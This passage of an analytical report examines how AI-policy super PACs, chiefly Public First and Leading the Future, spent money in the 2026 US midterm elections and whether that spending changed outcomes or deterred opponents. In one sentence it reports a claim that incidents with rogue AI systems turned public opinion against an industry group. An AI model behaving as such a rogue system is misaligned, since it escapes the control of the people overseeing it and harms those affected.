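By August, the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs, and its researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. The collection covers the whole industry, including committees funded by Meta and Google, so it gives no separate figure for Public First. The Texas Tribune made a similar criticism of both networks in Texas, where it found committees with generic names running advertisements that did not mention AI.

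Public First Action also paid for advertisements itself. Its first, in February, praised Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for two bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. Praising the second bill was awkward for a group that defends state laws, because the bill would enact the national framework that Trump had called for in an order aimed at those laws. An advertising campaign for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries, began at about the same time, but Defending Our Values PAC paid for it, so it appears in the table.

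In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to support Republicans, starting with more than $7 million of advertising for Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the nonprofit would later promote a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of semiconductors or had kept preemption out of the annual defence bill. Hawley won a six-year term in 2024 and was not on the ballot in 2026, but an advertisement thanking him could still show other Republicans that supporting AI rules brings favourable publicity at home.

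The nonprofit has a reason to talk about AI because its campaigning is limited, and an advertisement about a bill is easier to present as policy work than one about a candidate's character. The super PACs have no such limit and can use whatever message is most likely to win votes.

### The Florida governor's race

Both AI networks supported Donalds for governor of Florida. Each had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him by mid-August, according to figures from the firm AdImpact published in Insurance Journal. Leading the Future used its advertisements to promote Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI in them. Public First Action used its own to praise Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" in protecting children from harm by AI.

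Donalds had given both networks grounds to claim him. In private conversations and questionnaires he had endorsed a light federal standard, as Leading the Future wanted. He had also supported Governor Ron DeSantis's view that states must act to protect children, and Stewart said he was "unequivocal" that states should have a role. Donalds was the favourite in both the primary and the general election. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, said that the rivals "agree money gets you in the room". Public First's spending in Florida fits that description better than it fits the promise to defend politicians whom the AI industry attacks, since nobody in the industry was attacking Donalds.

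### The gap between claimed and reported spending

Bloomberg reported on 7 November 2026 that Public First said it had spent more than $63 million. Its super PACs' independent expenditures total $26.4 million, leaving at least $36.6 million unexplained.

Much of the difference is probably spending that the FEC's figure leaves out. Independent expenditures exclude advertisements that praise a senator's bill without urging a vote, spending on a governor's race, and salaries and polling. If Public First Action spent all of the $15 million it announced for Republicans, that would account for about two fifths of the difference. The gift to Abundant Future PAC accounts for another $500,000. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had also spent about $1.6 million more in total than all the independent expenditures it had reported by December, so it must have spent at least that much on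 other things.

These items leave roughly $20 million unaccounted for. The nonprofit's earlier advertisements in Tennessee and New Jersey, its staff and its lobbying would explain some of that, but the group has not published a breakdown. It may also have counted some money twice, by including both the nonprofit's $24.3 million in gifts to the super PACs and the advertising those gifts paid for.

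Some of the nonprofit's advertising should appear elsewhere in federal records. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* page lists the group as a filer of electioneering communications. These are broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election and reach the relevant voters, even without telling them how to vote. The category would not include online advertisements, most of what the group broadcast months before an election, or its support for Donalds as a candidate for governor, so even complete electioneering reports could not confirm the $63 million. The published figures do not resolve the gap either. The nonprofit's tax return for 2026 should show its total spending and its grants to other groups, but it would normally not be due until mid-2027.

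## Did the spending change who won?

There is little evidence that Public First's money decided any race on 3 November 2026. Bloomberg counted 10 winners among the 17 congressional candidates the network had backed, but results in the contested seats split almost entirely by party, with the network's Democrats winning and all but one of its Republicans losing. The money was more likely to affect results in the primaries, where the network spent most of it.

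### The results

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups competing over AI policy, that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The guide also gives results for nine of Public First's candidates.

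| Candidate | Party | Seat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado 8th | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7th | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7th | Won |
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California 11th | Won |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35th | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2nd | Lost |
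| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25th | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9th | Lost |

Rutinel is on the list because Public First spent against his opponent, Representative Gabe Evans.

The list leaves out Foushee, Maloy, Hern, Cowan and Allred, who ran in seats that looked safe for their parties. If all five won, the network had ten winners, which is probably how Bloomberg reached its figure. Even if Bores was one of Bloomberg's seven losers, two of the seven would still be unidentified. They may be candidates whom only the nonprofit promoted.

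*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that four races in which AI or crypto groups had an interest were too close to call the next morning. None involved a Public First candidate, so the late counts did not change the group's record.

### Why the win rate is a poor measure

A political network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to the losing side.

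Public First's ten winners divide in a similar way. Wiener and the five candidates missing from Gage's list probably account for six of them, all in safe seats. The other eight candidates it backed ran in seats either party could realistically have won. Someone who knew nothing about Public First and predicted a Democratic win in every one of those races would have been right seven times out of eight.

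The exception was Ricketts, who kept his Nebraska seat against an independent, Dan Osborn. Public First spent about $263,000 supporting Ricketts in the primary. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, so if outside money decided the race, it was almost certainly Fairshake's.

Marques's defeat shows how strong the national swing was. He lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though Public First spent $960,000 on his primary, crypto groups spent more than $200,000 supporting him, and a new map favoured Republicans.

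Public First's advertising was meant to win Marques the nomination, and he won it, so his later defeat does not prove that the advertising failed. The network also supported De La Cruz, Singer and Mealer in their Republican primaries. All four candidates won their nominations and then lost the election, so the spending added no ally to Congress, whether or not it swayed the primaries.

The network's primary record looks much better. After the New York primary, CNBC reported that Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and that all of them except Bores had won. But 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had also won their primaries, and two had yet to face voters. The two networks have opposite aims, so their similar records suggest that both were good at picking likely winners.

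Primaries in safe seats are still where the money is most likely to have changed who went to Congress. In these primaries, Public First spent the most on Bores, followed by Foushee and Maloy, who were both sitting members and already had the advantages of incumbency.

The national swing cannot explain which Democrat won Wiener's race, because San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any year. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Wiener. The money may have helped, but Wiener was already a prominent legislator.

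### How to isolate the effect of the money

To estimate what the money did, an analyst would need to know what would have happened without it. Pre-election forecasts offer one baseline. For each race, the analyst subtracts the forecast margin from the actual margin. In 2026 that would not be enough, because if the forecasts underestimated Democrats everywhere, every Democrat whom Public First supported would seem to have benefited from its help. The analyst therefore also has to subtract the average miss in similar districts where the network did not spend:

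effect ≈ (result − forecast) in funded races − (result − forecast) in similar unfunded races

Suppose Rutinel beat the forecast by five points. If Democrats in similar districts without Public First's money beat theirs by four, the estimated effect of the money is one point, and if they beat theirs by five, it is zero.

Even this comparison would be weak evidence of Public First's effect, because the network did not choose its races at random. If it was good at spotting candidates who were already gaining support, its spending would seem to have helped them whether or not it did. Other groups also spent money, including You Can Push Back, which put $977,000 behind Rutinel in his primary.

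There are also too few races to detect an effect. Carson told CNBC that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but its super PACs reported spending on only 16 candidates, and just eight of the network's candidates were in contested general elections. If local factors typically push a result five points away from its forecast, the average gap over eight races is uncertain by nearly two points in either direction. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can probably shift a House general election by less than that. In their tallies, White and Gage counted wins and dollars, and neither compared results with forecasts.

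### Leading the Future's results

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races that Gage lists for it. Its candidates were Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st District and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st. The network spent more on Graham than on any other general election candidate. Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records, while Stan put the total at $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham, had called her "Data Center Darline".

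Leading the Future's winning candidates were mostly in safe seats. Gage names one exception, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Public First's candidate, the Republican Singer, in Florida's 25th District. But the national swing also favoured Moskowitz. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans, so party explains its defeats just as well as it explains Public First's.

White reads the results as a rejection of crypto and AI money. In the first 12 competitive races called, groups from the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of crypto money had gone into one race, Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate in Ohio, so the totals are weak evidence about the AI networks. White also lists Rutinel's win as a success for the AI industry's safety side.

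Leading the Future ended the election with more than $20 million unspent, so a lack of money does not explain why it stayed out of contested races. Hashim and Irwin describe trouble with its donors. It reported no new donations between July and September, Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted contributing. The network told Politico that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and would be active in 2028. It may have been saving the money for 2028, or it may have seen no good way to spend it in 2026.

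### The populist groups

Two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent their money attacking candidates. Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June to oppose Leading the Future, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Its supporters include technology workers and teachers' unions. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls both groups "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who benefits from it.

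All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets in the general election. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so they had ten targets between them, nine of whom were Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Only the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California's 34th District, clearly went against the wave.

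The populist groups' perfect score looks far better than Public First's 10 out of 17, but they were mostly attacking Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, while Public First had committed to supporting both parties. In a Republican year, the populists' score would probably have been much lower, and Public First's might have changed little. If the wave explains the populists' record, it also helps explain the wins by Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks.

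### Did Public First deter its opponents?

Public First hoped to change how politicians and donors behaved as well as who won. After the election it described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson told Politico, "We showed our might." If Public First made it riskier to oppose AI rules, Leading the Future should have attacked fewer supporters of those rules once the group began to defend them.

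Leading the Future did retreat. Sledge found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By then Leading the Future was helping politicians it might once have opposed. It spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin list the safety groups' money as one of several reasons for Leading the Future's troubles.

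The 5% figure is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because it covers both networks. Public First held the more popular position on AI, yet it also avoided most contested general elections. Both networks may have preferred primaries because money has more effect there. When Leading the Future entered contested races, Public First's super PACs reported no spending against Graham, Flint or Buckhout. Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint and Buckhout instead, spending $612,000 against Buckhout.

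The Bores primary may also have discouraged Leading the Future for a reason unrelated to Public First, since the winner was another sponsor of the RAISE Act.

Public anger at AI and data centres is the main rival explanation for the retreat. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Hashim and Irwin, whose publication favours AI regulation, also say public opinion was the most important cause. They argue that Leading the Future committed itself to positions that a series of incidents with rogue AI systems made untenable.

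There is plenty of evidence that the anger was real:

- Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states.
- Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant (2026), *A generative election*.
- Winners returned to the subject on election night. Hendrix (2026), in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, quotes Brown telling supporters, "I do not work for data centers."

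It is less certain how much this anger moved votes for Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in a *New York Times*/Siena poll before the election, which let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that result and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. The two kinds of question measure different things, since voters asked directly about AI can call it one of several major factors, while those who may name only one issue usually name the economy.

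Hashim and colleagues concluded that AI played a "small but meaningful role" by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. They quoted Carson's view that politics depends on bringing together "intense voters", even when they are few. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) called AI's effect on the congressional results unclear and noted that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI. They were writing in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that wants stronger rules and so had reason to claim a larger effect.

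Public anger explains more of the retreat than Public First's money does. That anger also appeared in local ballot measures and more than a hundred campaigns in which the network had reported no spending, and it would have made Leading the Future's help awkward for candidates even without a rival fund. Public First probably added to the pressure in New York, where it made the fight expensive and drew attention to who was paying for the attacks.

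### After the election

Members of both parties have treated the results as a mandate on AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, called election day a "paradigm-shifting moment" for AI policy but predicted that Democrats would divide over what to do. One camp they describe wants independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports, much as Public First does. Sean Spicer, President Trump's former press secretary, argued that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028 (Spicer, 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

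By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three, is co-leading a draft of the SAFE AI Act with two Democrats. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

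Maloy's sponsorship is the closest connection so far between the network's spending and legislation, since Defending Our Values PAC spent $1 million on her primary. Hashim and colleagues do not attribute her sponsorship to that money, and no reporting up to early December appears to tie the network's spending to any bill or vote. Maloy was already working on AI legislation before the committee supported her, so it may have backed her because of her views. Leading the Future's support for Moran, who had co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, also illustrates that financial support for a politician does not show who influenced whom.

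Transformer expects AI spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed that of 2026, and Hashim predicts that Leading the Future will return with a more partisan plan. Carson is reportedly interested in running for president. Federal candidates may not run super PACs, so he would have to give up Jobs and Democracy PAC if he ran.
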